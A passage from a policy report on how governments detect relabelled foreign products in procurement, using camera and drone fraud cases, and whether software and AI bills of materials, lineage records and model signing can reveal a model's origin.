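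The products often still carried their makers' names. In November 2018 Cabasso complained to a supplier that the supplier's initials were on its circuit boards, and said that similar markings from another manufacturer had already lost him several potential customers. The supplier agreed to remove them. A month later Aventura's executives found that a video server was sending messages to customers' computers with a third manufacturer's name in plain text. A customer had also found the name in the operating system of a sample. An employee of the manufacturer replied that the text in the messages could not be changed, and Cabasso insisted that customers must not be able to see it. Composer 2's Chinese base model was discovered in much the same way.

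One clue came in August 2018, when a member of the Air Force saw Chinese characters on the screen of a body camera, one of 25 that Aventura had sold to the service. A specialist downloaded the camera's firmware, the software built into the device, and found image files of the logos of the US Air Force, China's Ministry of Public Security and a Chinese manufacturer. Someone had saved all three files with the same program on a computer set to a Chinese time zone, so the manufacturer evidently knew that the Air Force was likely to use the camera.

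Customs officers gathered more evidence by intercepting shipments and secretly marking the goods. In April 2019 they marked a night vision camera from China that matched a $13,500 order from the navy. Two weeks later it arrived at a submarine base in Connecticut. They also marked turnstiles that the Department of Energy had ordered for a site in Tennessee at a price of about $156,000. The crates reached the site with traces of glue where the Chinese shipping labels had been. When a department investigator called to ask, an Aventura executive said the turnstiles were American.

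Nine federal bodies besides the prosecutors' office commented on the guilty plea, and none described a discovery made by a contracting officer checking a representation. Cabasso had warned GSA about this kind of fraud in November 2016, when he wrote to accuse 12 other contractors of selling a Chinese manufacturer's goods. Aventura was importing from the same manufacturer at the time.

Checking the company's leadership might not have helped either. Cabasso had a long history of fraud convictions, according to New York Daily News (2024), but Aventura presented his wife as its chief executive to compete for contracts reserved for businesses run by women.

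### New paint and new software

White-labelling means selling another manufacturer's product under one's own brand. It is common and usually legal, but it makes a ban on named suppliers much harder to enforce. Aventura white-labelled goods and falsely claimed to have made them itself. Packetalk, a surveillance company in New Jersey, allegedly used white-labelling to evade section 889 itself.

In January 2024 federal prosecutors charged Packetalk's chief executive, Tamer Zakhary, with three counts of wire fraud and one of making false statements. They alleged that he had told police departments, sheriffs and other local agencies that his cameras complied with section 889 when he knew they did not. His customers bought at least $35 million of equipment from mid-2019 through 2022, more than $15 million of it with federal money, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *New Jersey man indicted for selling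 banned Chinese cameras*.

In emails included in the complaint, Zakhary asked the manufacturer to change the cameras' colours and branding, and its staff warned him that buyers using federal money faced limits on its products. He also asked for a discount, arguing that competing manufacturers weren't blacklisted. If a ban lowers the price that sellers willing to disguise a product pay for it, it also raises their profit from doing so. Companies have a similar incentive to disguise Chinese models, since many are free to download.

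Zakhary told the FBI that he believed the cameras complied because they ran Packetalk's software. He described what he had bought as "shells". Cursor's Lee Robinson made a more defensible version of this argument about Composer 2. Both arguments treat the seller's own contribution as the part that counts. Zakhary's is weak under Section 889, because a surveillance system cannot work without a camera, whoever wrote the software. Section 1532 has no such test for essential components, so the argument would be stronger for the maker of a model derived from DeepSeek's.

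The complaint did not name the manufacturer of the cameras. 404 Media matched one of the pictured cameras to a product on Dahua's website, but Inside Government Contracts identified the manufacturer as Hikvision. New Jersey's attorney general had certified Packetalk as a vendor for the state's number-plate reader programme about a year after the FBI began investigating the company.

### Affiliates, drones and antivirus software

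An affiliate of a banned company can truthfully label its cameras with its own name, which a buyer looking for Hikvision's name wouldn't recognize, and it can change that name at any time. The Defense Department could count such cameras in 2019 because its intelligence office had compiled a list and some manufacturers had volunteered that the ban covered their products. A contracting officer without the list would have had to research each manufacturer's ownership.

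The American Security Drone Act, which Congress passed in December 2023, bars agencies from buying drones that certain foreign companies manufacture or assemble. In 2024 Anzu Robotics, a company in Texas, began to sell a drone based on technology it had openly licensed from DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the market. A ban based on who makes the drone can miss what its drafters were worried about, because a licence allows another company to make nearly the same machine. Similarly, a company that trains a student model on DeepSeek's outputs reproduces much of what DeepSeek built without using any of DeepSeek's parts.

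The ban on Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, was easier to enforce. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian agencies 30 days to identify Kaspersky products on their systems and 90 days to begin removing them. Congress added a statutory ban that December. An installed program has a name, recognisable files and usually its publisher's digital signature, so an administrator can search thousands of computers for it remotely.

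GAO's audit provides a small example of how much easier it is to find and remove banned software than hardware. The audit covered only hardware, but Homeland Security also found software made by section 889 companies on its network. The department removed the software and searched again to confirm it was gone. The Defense Department needed staff in many buildings to find its cameras, and six years later it could not say what had happened to all of them.

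Searching for Kaspersky software worked well because most copies were unaltered and carried Kaspersky's name. Other companies licensed its code and built it into their own products, where a search for Kaspersky's name might miss it. Homeland Security's directive did not cover this embedded code. The later ban in the FAR does, but an agency would usually depend on the supplier to disclose it.

### The same methods with a model

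An agency could find an exact copy of a published model as easily as it found Kaspersky's software. An official with DeepSeek's original file could calculate its hash and search the agency's servers for a match. A quantised or fine-tuned copy would have a different hash, so this search would miss it. Models are also easier to disguise than antivirus programs, because the buyer of a language model expects the seller to have customised it. The table matches each method with its closest equivalent for models.

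| Case | How the government or public found out | Equivalent with a model | Clues that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aventura sold Chinese cameras as its own American products | Chinese characters on a screen, firmware and marked shipments | A company says it trained a model that it really downloaded | Staff who know the truth, training records, perhaps traces in the weights |
| Packetalk allegedly sold a banned company's cameras under its own brand | An FBI investigation, which produced the seller's emails | A company renames another developer's model | A forgotten identifier, as with Composer 2 |
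| Aventura had a supplier's initials taken off circuit boards | Emails between Aventura and the supplier | A seller deletes the developer's name from the model card and settings | The model's behaviour, which a change of name does not affect |
| Packetalk's chief executive argued that new software made the cameras compliant | He told the FBI | A company fine-tunes a banned model and calls the result its own | The base developer's weights, in altered form |
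| Affiliates sold cameras under their own names | The Defense Department's list and manufacturers' disclosures | A banned developer's affiliate publishes a model from a new account | Company ownership records |
| Anzu sold a drone based on licensed DJI technology | The company disclosed it | A company trains a student on a banned model's outputs | The developer's own records, and habits the student learned |
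| Agencies had Kaspersky software on their computers | A search for the product | An agency has an exact copy of a banned model | A matching hash, until someone changes the file |

To disguise the origin of its cameras, Aventura had to ask factories to remove their initials, pay them through banks and bring the goods past customs officers. Each step left evidence for investigators. An engineer can download a model and rename it without writing to the developer, paying anyone or shipping anything, so the main witnesses would be the engineer's colleagues.

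Evasion is harder for model sellers in one respect, because a single discovery can expose a model's origin to all its customers, while relabelled cameras may each need a separate inspection. When a developer found Kimi's identifier in Cursor's traffic, the discovery applied to every customer using Composer 2. An agency that kept a list of the AI products it used, and so knew it had bought Cursor, could have acted on the news the same day.

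## What did software bills of materials change in government buying?

An agency that knows it has bought Cursor still depends on the seller to tell it what components the product contains. The US government began asking software makers for this information in 2021. The White House's *Executive Order 14028* (2021), which President Biden signed that May, directed the Commerce Department to issue guidance on securing the software that agencies buy. Under the guidance, makers would give buyers a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of components, for each product. They would also keep accurate data on the "provenance (i.e., origin)" of their code and, as far as practicable, attest to the provenance of any open-source software in it. The order thus treated listing components and recording their origin as separate duties.

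### What an entry contains

Two months later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021). It lists seven data fields that an SBOM should contain at minimum: each component's supplier, name, version and other identifiers, which components include which, who wrote the SBOM, and when.

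*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of an SBOM for deepface, an open-source program that analyses faces. The table shows the SBOM's entry for one component.

| Field | Entry | What a buyer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Tim Esler | Find out whom to ask about the component |
| Name | facenet-pytorch | Recognise the component |
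| Version | 2.5.3 | Check whether a flaw affects this release |
| Licence | MIT | Check the terms of use |
| Package URL | `pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3` | Let a computer look the component up in a database |

Security staff mostly need such entries when somebody announces a flaw. In December 2021 the public learned of one in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to keep logs. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Suppose the contractor in Virginia had already been selling its document assistant, and the assistant's search tool contained Log4j 2.14.1, a vulnerable version. An agency with SBOMs from all its suppliers could have searched them for Log4j and found the assistant within minutes.

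The agency would then have checked whether the contractor had issued a security advisory. One common type, the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), states in machine-readable form whether a flaw affects a product, since a product can contain a faulty component without running the faulty part. If the assistant was affected, the agency would have updated or disconnected it. Without SBOMs, the agency would have had to write to every supplier and wait for answers.

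A search that finds nothing is also useful if the SBOMs are complete. NTIA calls this the ability to "prove the negative", but its minimum standard did not guarantee it. An SBOM had to list only the components a product used directly, with enough detail to trace the rest. If the search tool included Log4j only through another package, an SBOM that met the standard could have omitted it.

### From one form to each agency's choice

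OMB turned the order into instructions for agencies in September 2022 with memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022). The memorandum required agencies to obtain a self-attestation, which is the software maker's own written statement, with no outside check, that it followed the government's secure development practices. An agency could also ask for an SBOM if the software was critical enough, but SBOMs were never a general condition of selling software to the federal government.

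In June 2023 OMB narrowed the requirement in a second memorandum, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (M-23-16), which postponed the deadlines and asked for attestations only from the maker of the finished product. OMB also exempted proprietary software that anyone can obtain free, because its users "have no opportunity to negotiate with the producer". Under these rules, only the contractor would have had to attest for the document assistant, not the foreign laboratory or the volunteer who quantised its model. The contractor would have attested, among other practices, to keeping provenance data on other people's code, but the agency would not automatically have seen those data.

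The attestation form came out in March 2024, according to Inside Government Contracts. The new deadlines gave agencies until about June to collect attestations for critical software and until about September for the rest, three and six months after the form's approval. On 23 January 2026 the Trump administration's OMB rescinded both memoranda, so the full requirement lasted roughly 16 months.

OMB's director, Russell Vought, gave the reasons in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). He criticised "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and argued that the old policy had distracted agencies from setting requirements suited to their own risks and had neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, but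 each now decides what assurance it needs. An agency may keep using the form, and may require suppliers by contract to provide a current SBOM on request. For a cloud service, that SBOM should describe the production environment, which is the software running when staff use the service.

SAFECode, a software industry group that promotes secure development, replied that it had not found the attestation "especially burdensome". A company with a mature security programme would already follow the practices on the form and only had to confirm this. SAFECode's main concern had been that the form left out some practices that NIST recommends. It valued one baseline for the whole government, because a supplier could sign once for every agency and agencies did not have to use scarce expertise to write their own requirements. If each agency now creates its own form, suppliers will spend time on paperwork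 that they could have spent on security.

Neither Vought nor SAFECode offers figures on what the attestations cost or achieved, and SAFECode's argument applies best to companies that could sign easily. Vought has a point that a signed form provides little information about a particular product. But letting each agency write its own form wouldn't make the signatures more reliable and would probably add to the burden he complained of.

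The legal change for SBOMs themselves was small, since agencies could ask for them before January 2026 and still can. The larger loss was the plan for sharing them. The 2021 order said that SBOMs are more valuable when an agency can search them together in one repository. M-22-18 told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a government-wide repository for attestations and supporting documents, and the rescission removed that instruction.

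After the 2021 order, small groups in the US Army experimented with requesting SBOMs in contracts, and by 2024 suppliers such as Splunk were regularly delivering them to large customers, TechTarget reports. Evidence that agencies read the SBOMs they collected is harder to find. OMB had planned to count the products that did not meet its requirements and the extensions and waivers in force. Those figures would have shown which attestations were missing, but not whether anyone had read an SBOM and acted on it.

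### More fields in 2026

In July 2026, CISA and 17 partner agencies, most of them foreign, replaced NTIA's minimum. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) has 17 data fields instead of seven. The new fields include a hash and a licence for each component, the name of the tool that made the SBOM, and the author's digital signature. The SBOM should now cover every component, including the components of components. These recommendations bind a supplier only if a contract or a law adopts them.

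CISA also now says that an author who leaves an SBOM field empty should state whether the information is unknown or withheld, and that the buyer may treat the SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential data. This would help an agency distinguish a contractor that doesn't know which base model it uses from one that is withholding that information.

The other change replaces "Supplier Name" with "Component Producer", meaning the one organisation that created the component. The old term was ambiguous because a supplier could be just a distributor, so Hugging Face might have qualified as the supplier of the volunteer's quantised model. The new term excludes Hugging Face, but it does not settle whether the producer is the volunteer, the fine-tuning company or the foreign laboratory. CISA accepts that some ambiguity remains and leaves AI-specific fields to a separate G7 document.

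In 2021, NTIA asked buyers to tolerate occasional honest mistakes in SBOMs. CISA later dropped that request, saying tools had improved enough that recipients "can expect SBOM data to be accurate". Recent tests of the tools give much less reason to expect accuracy.

### How accurate the lists are

In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used SBOM tools on 2,050 projects written in JavaScript and 1,276 in Rust. Boinot works for ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, which is one of CISA's partners on the new minimum. For each project, the team created a fresh lockfile, which records the exact version of every package an installation uses, and checked how many of those packages each tool listed.

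| Tool | JavaScript packages listed | Rust packages listed |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% |

The low JavaScript figures are not all errors, because Syft and Trivy generally leave out packages used only during development, such as testing tools. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program needed and none of the 4,930 development packages. A buyer who cares only about the delivered program might prefer that list, although attackers have also used development packages to get into products. But Syft includes development packages for projects that use certain other package managers, so a buyer can't tell from the SBOM which rule Syft followed.

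Other gaps come from mistakes or odd design. cdxgen skips any folder named "examples", even if it contains a lockfile. When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty SBOMs. An automated search of an empty SBOM would find no vulnerable components, and a hurried official might wrongly conclude that the software has none.

Python, the language of most AI software, has a similar problem. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that when Syft and Trivy read a common type of Python file that lists a project's requirements, they recorded only the packages listed with an exact version and missed the other packages that those depend on.

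Wang and colleagues compared six tools by generating 55,444 SBOMs from 3,287 real projects, in two rounds a year apart. In the first round, the average agreement between two tools about which packages a project contained was 7.84% for C and C++, 10.09% for Python and 12.77% for Java. Some of the disagreement arises because one of the two main SBOM formats lists the product itself among its components and the other does not. But the team had removed the most common naming differences before comparing the lists, and a year of updates to the tools did not close the gaps.

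Inconsistent names cause trouble even when two tools find the same component. In one of Prado's projects, the package `@hot-loader/react-dom` was installed under the alias `react-dom`. Syft reported the real name, but the other two tools reported the alias, which is also the name of a much better-known package. An agency searching for a flaw in either package could get the wrong answer. Medical device makers have had enough problems of this kind that MITRE has published on the subject twice in two years, the second time in *Considerations for Managing Challenges in Software Bill of Materials* (2026).

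The tools also often miss software installed by hand. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a study of more than 3,500 container images (ready-to-run bundles of a program and the software it needs). About half contained at least one manually installed package, and prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of those installations. A contractor who downloads a model file and copies it onto a server installs it in much the same way.

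The results are worst for the supplier field, the one closest to origin. None of the three tools in Prado's test ever filled it in. In Wang and colleagues' test, one tool filled it in for 79% of packages on average, but the others left it blank for most. This is partly because the information may not exist. Wang's team built a reference set from 100 Python projects, using official databases and checks by two researchers, and could verify the supplier of only 513 of the 660 packages.

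By November 2024, CISA was working with Carnegie Mellon University to find out why SBOMs differ, according to Livesay (2024) in *CISA, Carnegie Mellon launch SBOM harmonization project comparing transparency processes*. Prado and colleagues blame the standards more than the tools, because the standards describe in detail how to record a component but not precisely which components to include.

### A legal duty in Europe

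The European Union has gone further than the United States and made SBOMs compulsory. According to OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers to create, maintain and retain an SBOM for every product with digital elements that they sell in the EU. This requirement applies from December 2027. From September 2026, manufacturers must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

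The duty covers sales to any customer, so a ministry does not need a special contract term to make the manufacturer write an SBOM, but it may need one to see it. The SBOM is part of the product's technical documentation, which market surveillance authorities can request, but the manufacturer may choose whether to show it to customers. The Act's minimum also covers only top-level components, much as NTIA's did in 2021. An American agency that negotiates for an SBOM could therefore see more than a European one that relies on the law, although European manufacturers will answer to a regulator if the SBOM is wrong.

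### Why a list is weak evidence of origin

Better tools would make SBOMs more useful for finding flaws but would help less with provenance, because the supplier usually writes or commissions the SBOM and may have a reason to hide a component's origin. When a flaw appears in Log4j, the supplier and the buyer both want to find it, so most omissions will be accidental. But a contractor whose document assistant ran on DeepSeek would lose its defence work if it listed the model truthfully, and it could hide the model by deleting a few lines from a text file.

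The author's signature would not reveal the deletion, because it only confirms who issued the SBOM and that nobody has changed it since. CISA's minimum does not cover checking an SBOM for accuracy and completeness, though CISA mentions that buyers can use software that analyses a finished program to look for unlisted components.

Even an accurate SBOM can omit information an official wants. Its fields identify a component well enough to look it up in a database of flaws, but none of the 17 covers the producer's country or owners. The required relationship between components is that one includes or needs another. In 2021 NTIA described another relationship, "derivation" or "descendancy", for a component made by changing another, but neither NTIA nor CISA included it in the minimum. CISA only suggests in a footnote that authors may record copied code as a dependency. An SBOM with every required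 field could therefore list a model that an American company fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights as a single component, with the American company as its producer.

The tools' poor record also protects a dishonest supplier. NTIA warned that buyers' tolerance of mistakes should not extend to "intentional obfuscation or willful ignorance", and the False Claims Act punishes false statements only if they are made knowingly or recklessly. If an investigator found DeepSeek's model in a product whose SBOM omitted it, the contractor could reply that its tool had missed the file. Because the tools often miss things, the government would need other evidence, such as an email or a witness, to prove otherwise.

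## Can a bill of materials describe an AI model?

In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published a list of additional SBOM fields for AI products. These fields cover some of what an ordinary SBOM omits about a model's origin. The agencies' G7 Cybersecurity Working Group calls a record with these fields an "SBOM for AI", another name for an AIBOM. ANSSI, the French agency, expects the list to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

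The list is not binding, but in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis tells companies to expect more requests for AIBOMs when they sell to governments and large businesses.

### Where the G7 list records origin

The list has 50 elements in seven clusters. The metadata cluster describes the AIBOM itself, including who wrote it, when, and with what tool. The other six cover the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure it runs on, its security and its performance. These elements supplement the ordinary SBOM fields, so a supplier that follows the guidance would provide both.

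A supplier can name several producers for one model. The working group's examples are companies involved in pretraining, later training or fine-tuning. This suits the document assistant from Virginia better than CISA's general rule for SBOMs, which allows only one producer per component. The foreign laboratory, the fine-tuning company and the volunteer who quantised the model could all be listed. But the group doesn't ask what each one did, and no element covers a producer's country or owners.

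The working group gave lineage no element of its own and put it inside "model description", a free-text element that also covers the model's capabilities and known limitations. Lineage here includes the model that a developer fine-tuned, any models used for distillation, and known derivatives. Free text makes this information hard to search reliably. An agency that searched thousands of AIBOMs for "DeepSeek" would find a supplier that wrote "fine-tuned from DeepSeek V3.2" but miss one that wrote "builds on a leading open model".

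A supplier could also record a model's ancestry under "dependency relationship", which covers software largely derived from other software. This makes the G7 list better than the general SBOM minimum that CISA published two months later, which leaves derivation out. However, the G7 group had in mind forked software, meaning a copy of a program that other developers then change, and it put the element in the metadata cluster, which is otherwise for facts about the AIBOM itself. A supplier might therefore not think to use it for a model.

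The element for a model's hash is useful only if the supplier has access to the model's file. An author who doesn't have the file may write "unknown", which will be the usual answer when a contractor uses a model through an API. The contractor in Virginia runs its own copy and can calculate the hash, but that would only identify the file, not show what it was derived from.

For datasets, the group asks about sources, collection methods, processing, labelling and the creator. It also asks how any synthetic data were produced, so a company that trained a student model on DeepSeek's outputs could disclose that here. For hardware, the only element is a link to "an existing HBOM", so a contractor has nothing to link to if its cloud company has never written one.

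The list is more helpful for finding out who receives the agency's data. Under "system data flow", a supplier describes how data move between components and which outside APIs the system uses. If the supplier answered truthfully, an agency could learn that its staff's questions go to a server in Hangzhou, even if the supplier said nothing about the model's origins.

### One assistant, two entries

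Suppose the contractor asks the fine-tuning company what its model is based on and gets an answer. The foreign laboratory calls its base model Larch, the fine-tuning company calls its version FormClerk, and the volunteer posted the quantised copy as FormClerk-small. (All three names are invented.) The table shows an honest AIBOM entry and one that leaves out the base model.

| G7 element | Honest entry | Entry without the base model |
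|---|---|---|
| System producer | The contractor | The contractor |
| Model name | FormClerk-small | FormClerk-small |
| Model producer | The foreign laboratory; the fine-tuning company; the volunteer | The fine-tuning company |
| Model description | Summarises case files and answers questions about them. Weak on tables. Quantised from FormClerk, which the fine-tuning company made from Larch. | Summarises case files and answers questions about them. Weak on tables. |
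| Model hash value | The hash of the contractor's file | The same hash |
| Model training properties | Links to Larch's model card and the fine-tuning company's notes | A link to the fine-tuning company's notes |
| Dataset provenance | Pretraining data: unknown. Fine-tuning data: official forms and letters that the fine-tuning company collected. | Official forms and letters that the fine-tuning company collected |
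| Infrastructure hardware | No HBOM available | No HBOM available |

A program that checks for empty fields would accept both entries. The entry without the base model contains no false statements, since the fine-tuning company produced a model and collected those forms. It omits the lineage that the working group wanted in the description, but a program cannot easily detect that a sentence is missing from a paragraph. The group also left implementation details outside its scope, so it provides no official test for entries.

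An expert might notice that something is missing, because official forms and letters are far too little text to teach a model English. Somebody must have pretrained it on other text. A contracting officer who buys laptops as well as language models is unlikely to notice the omission.

The honest entry also looks worse, because it names a foreign laboratory and records that nobody in Virginia knows what the pretraining data were. A contractor that never found out about Larch and truthfully wrote "base model unknown" would look worse too. Bidders who disclosed a problem under section 889 faced the same disadvantage.

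An AIBOM does give the government something to enforce. Friedman and Leiserson point out that if a buyer finds that a product differs from its bill of materials, the difference may be a breach of contract. The government might then have a remedy without having to prove, as the False Claims Act requires, that the contractor lied knowingly or recklessly. For the document assistant, this would work only if the contract required the contractor to state the model's lineage. A contract that asked only for an AIBOM "consistent with" the G7 list would leave room for dispute over how much detail the AIBOM had to give.

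### Recording ancestors in a form computers can read

Most SBOMs use one of two file formats, and both can now record which earlier models a model was derived from. One of them, CycloneDX, comes from OWASP, a software security foundation. Version 1.7 is a formal industry standard, Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), which an agency can cite in a contract.

In CycloneDX, a model is a component of the type "machine-learning-model". A component can have a "pedigree", and the pedigree can list "ancestors", which are components too and can have ancestors of their own. The relevant part of the honest entry would look like this:

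```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "FormClerk-small",
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "FormClerk",
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "Larch"
        }]
      }
    }]
  }
}
```

With entries like this, an agency that heard of a backdoor in Larch could search all its AIBOMs for the name and find the document assistant, which is two generations removed from Larch. The search would be much less reliable if the entries were free-text descriptions.

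The guidance on what to put in a pedigree is good but incomplete. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, recommends recording fine-tuning, quantisation, conversion between file formats, adapters, and pruning, which removes weights that contribute little. This list omits merging, although an author can name several ancestors. It also omits distillation, which the G7 group counts as lineage. Two suppliers could therefore follow respectable guidance and still describe the same distilled model differently.

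The guide's sample entry for Qwen-7B lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and Hugging Face as the supplier. This separates the company that made the model from the site that distributed it.

Another sample covers a version of Meta's Llama adapted by the company Unsloth. It lists Meta's model as the ancestor without giving its version, although the Qwen-7B entry gives the exact revision of its own model. If someone had tampered with one release of the ancestor, the buyer couldn't tell from such an entry whether its product was affected. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* has a better example, in which a fictional speech model's ancestor has a version number and links to further records.

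A supplier can omit the pedigree. The guide's entry for Qwen-7B has none, and the format could hardly require one, because a model trained from scratch has no ancestors to list. Software that checks the format therefore can't distinguish an original model from a derived one whose supplier omitted the pedigree. If the contractor deleted the pedigree from the example above, the remaining type and name would still be a valid component.

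An agency could deal with this in its contract by requiring the supplier to write "none" for a model without ancestors. A missing entry would then be a visible defect, and a supplier that wanted to hide Larch would have to make a false statement.

SPDX, the other main format, links items through named relationships. The relevant ones in its *RelationshipType* include "descendantOf" and "trainedOn". A contractor would record that FormClerk-small is a descendant of FormClerk, and FormClerk a descendant of Larch. SPDX defines "descendantOf" only as one item being a descendant of another, so it is unclear whether a distilled student counts. A careful author could record distillation by stating that the teacher "generates" a dataset and that the student was "trainedOn" it. An agency would have to follow both links to find the teacher.

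SPDX's rules for AI records reflect the format's long-standing focus on licensing. A record that conforms to SPDX's AI profile must state both the licence found in each AI package and the licence that the record's author concludes applies. The profile does not require the record to list the models that the package was derived from, so a contractor could leave out a foreign laboratory's model and still pass the conformance check.

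SPDX (2026) released a first candidate of version 3.1 in January, for testing only. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) reports that this version increases the relationship types from 59 to 76 and adds a section for hardware, so one record could connect a model to the chips it runs on. Bennet, who co-chairs the SPDX group on AI and datasets, lists checking bills of materials before purchase among the uses that the next candidate should illustrate.

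Bennet also describes a tool that drafts an AIBOM from source code, user guides, Hugging Face and other sources, and flags where they disagree, for example about a licence. The tool would save work, but it can't find unpublished facts. The fine-tuning company left the base-model field on Hugging Face blank, as publishers often do, so a tool that relied on its page would omit Larch from the AIBOM. Asking people would not always help either, since most of those Ajibode and colleagues surveyed had not traced a model beyond its immediate parent.

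### A shorter list and its hard fields

Friedman and Leiserson doubt that the G7 list can be the basis for a requirement. They argue that its elements, which are expressly "not mandatory", can't set a baseline the way NTIA's 2021 minimum for SBOMs did. Friedman led the federal work on SBOMs at NTIA and CISA, so he is comparing the G7's approach with his own.

The objection that the list doesn't create requirements is weaker than it sounds, because CISA's 2026 minimum for SBOMs also creates none, and an agency could make either list binding by writing it into a contract. The complaint about vagueness is more serious. If an agency asked for "security controls", one supplier might send a sentence and another 40 pages, and an official would have no basis for rejecting either.

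The memo's alternative has 21 fields, 12 for datasets and nine for models. The model fields are the name, version, identifiers, integrity reference, licence, supplier, origin, lineage and supporting documents. Because lineage has its own field, a contracting officer could at least see when it was empty. Friedman and Leiserson warn that lineage may be hard to document precisely after extensive retraining or merging. Naming the ancestor can still be easy, even when it is hard to tell how much of it survives. Anysphere, for example, retrained Kimi heavily to make Composer 2 and needed only one line to say so.

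Country of origin appears only among the dataset fields. Friedman and Leiserson treat it as one of the hard fields, along with a dataset's underlying sources, lineage and processing history. A collection of web pages may come from a hundred countries, and the person who assembled it may not know which. Friedman and Leiserson include these fields in their model legislation for an official to consider, but they think most need more work before a computer can handle them consistently.

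A bill of materials for an AI model lists the organisation behind it but not the country it comes from. An official applying section 1532's provisions on Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean companies would therefore have to look up where the organisation is based and who controls it. This takes a minute for DeepSeek but could take much longer for a volunteer who posts on Hugging Face under a nickname.

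Developers can object that these fields would expose trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers mark the gaps as known unknowns. They would do the same for models that unknown people have modified and for datasets without enough information about their sources. They hope visible gaps and pressure from buyers will gradually make disclosure normal.

The objection has more force for data than for lineage. A rival could learn a lot from a detailed account of how a developer chose and filtered its training text, but much less from the name of a base model that anyone can download. A developer may really be hiding the name to avoid embarrassment or a lost sale, and neither is a good reason for a government to accept the secrecy. Showing which data fields were withheld may not be enough, because if an agency had only three suppliers and all three withheld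 the same fields, it would have to buy from one of them anyway.

The Commerce Department faced a similar objection when it restricted Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. According to Morgan Lewis, the department first proposed that carmakers and importers of certain hardware file an SBOM or HBOM with their annual declarations. After companies complained that the information was sensitive, the final rule, in effect since March 2025, instead required them to certify that they had investigated their supply chains and to keep the evidence in case the department asked for it. An AI supplier could likewise keep its lineage records from competitors and still have to show them to an agency on request, though an agency with no suspicions might never ask.

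### From a list to a contract term

Friedman and Leiserson want procurement rules and a technical standard for AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) to develop together. They think either could work alone but that relying on just one is risky. Companies may dismiss a standard drawn up by experts as an academic exercise if no buyer has asked for it. If agencies demand AIBOMs before there is a standard, each may ask for something different, and suppliers will have good reason to fight the requirement.

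Under a plan in a memo published by the Institute for Security and Technology, contractors would begin by keeping an inventory of what is in each AI system, including models, datasets, tools and outside services. The inventory would have to let them quickly determine whether a newly discovered problem affected the system. Meanwhile, a neutral nonprofit would bring together developers, cloud companies, agencies and others to agree on the fields of an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). The institute is a nonprofit that does this kind of work, so it might benefit from the plan.

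Friedman and Leiserson's model legislation gives an official 540 days to settle the minimum elements of an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), and another 180 days to require a change in the procurement rules so that every contract for an AI system includes one. Anysphere released Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 within about two months of each other, so the models in use will have changed many times over those nearly two years. They therefore advise legislators not to fix the AIBOM's fields in statute. The inventory could start sooner because it needs no agreed format. It would have helped the officials who had to find out in 2026 which of their products contained Claude.

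According to Morgan Lewis, companies seeking US approval for what the law calls "cyber devices" have had to give the Food and Drug Administration an ordinary SBOM since March 2023, and the agency may refuse to accept an application if the SBOM is inadequate. The SBOM must cover commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. A manufacturer could probably meet this requirement without listing the earlier models from which a model in the device was derived, but it shows that a regulator can turn away a product because its component list is incomplete.

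CISA cites technical guidelines from CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team, that cover AIBOMs and HBOMs as well as SBOMs. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act requires technical documentation that includes software components, training methods and data provenance, though it doesn't require an AIBOM by name. Morgan Lewis thinks companies could use work on the G7 elements to meet some of these requirements.

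In the United States, GSA's clause accepts subcontractors' attestations and a contractor's own diligence records as evidence of origin, and an AIBOM could be one of those records. Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to keep AIBOMs internally already, possibly because it expects the government to require them. A contractor that kept AIBOMs would have asked the fine-tuning company about its base model before offering the document assistant for sale.

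## Can signatures and training records prove how a model was made?

An AIBOM contains only what its author chose to write. While making a model, a developer can create better evidence by signing the files, keeping signed records of the training, or letting someone else repeat part of the work. Stronger evidence generally requires more resources, and the strongest is practical only for small models or small changes to large ones.

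### Signing a file

The security foundation OpenSSF publishes a specification for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the free tool that goes with it, which engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer helped build. The fine-tuning company could use the tool to sign FormClerk, the model it made from the foreign laboratory's Larch.

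The tool calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the weights and settings. It writes each hash and its file's location into a list called a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. The company then signs the manifest with a private key, and the tool saves the signature in a separate file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

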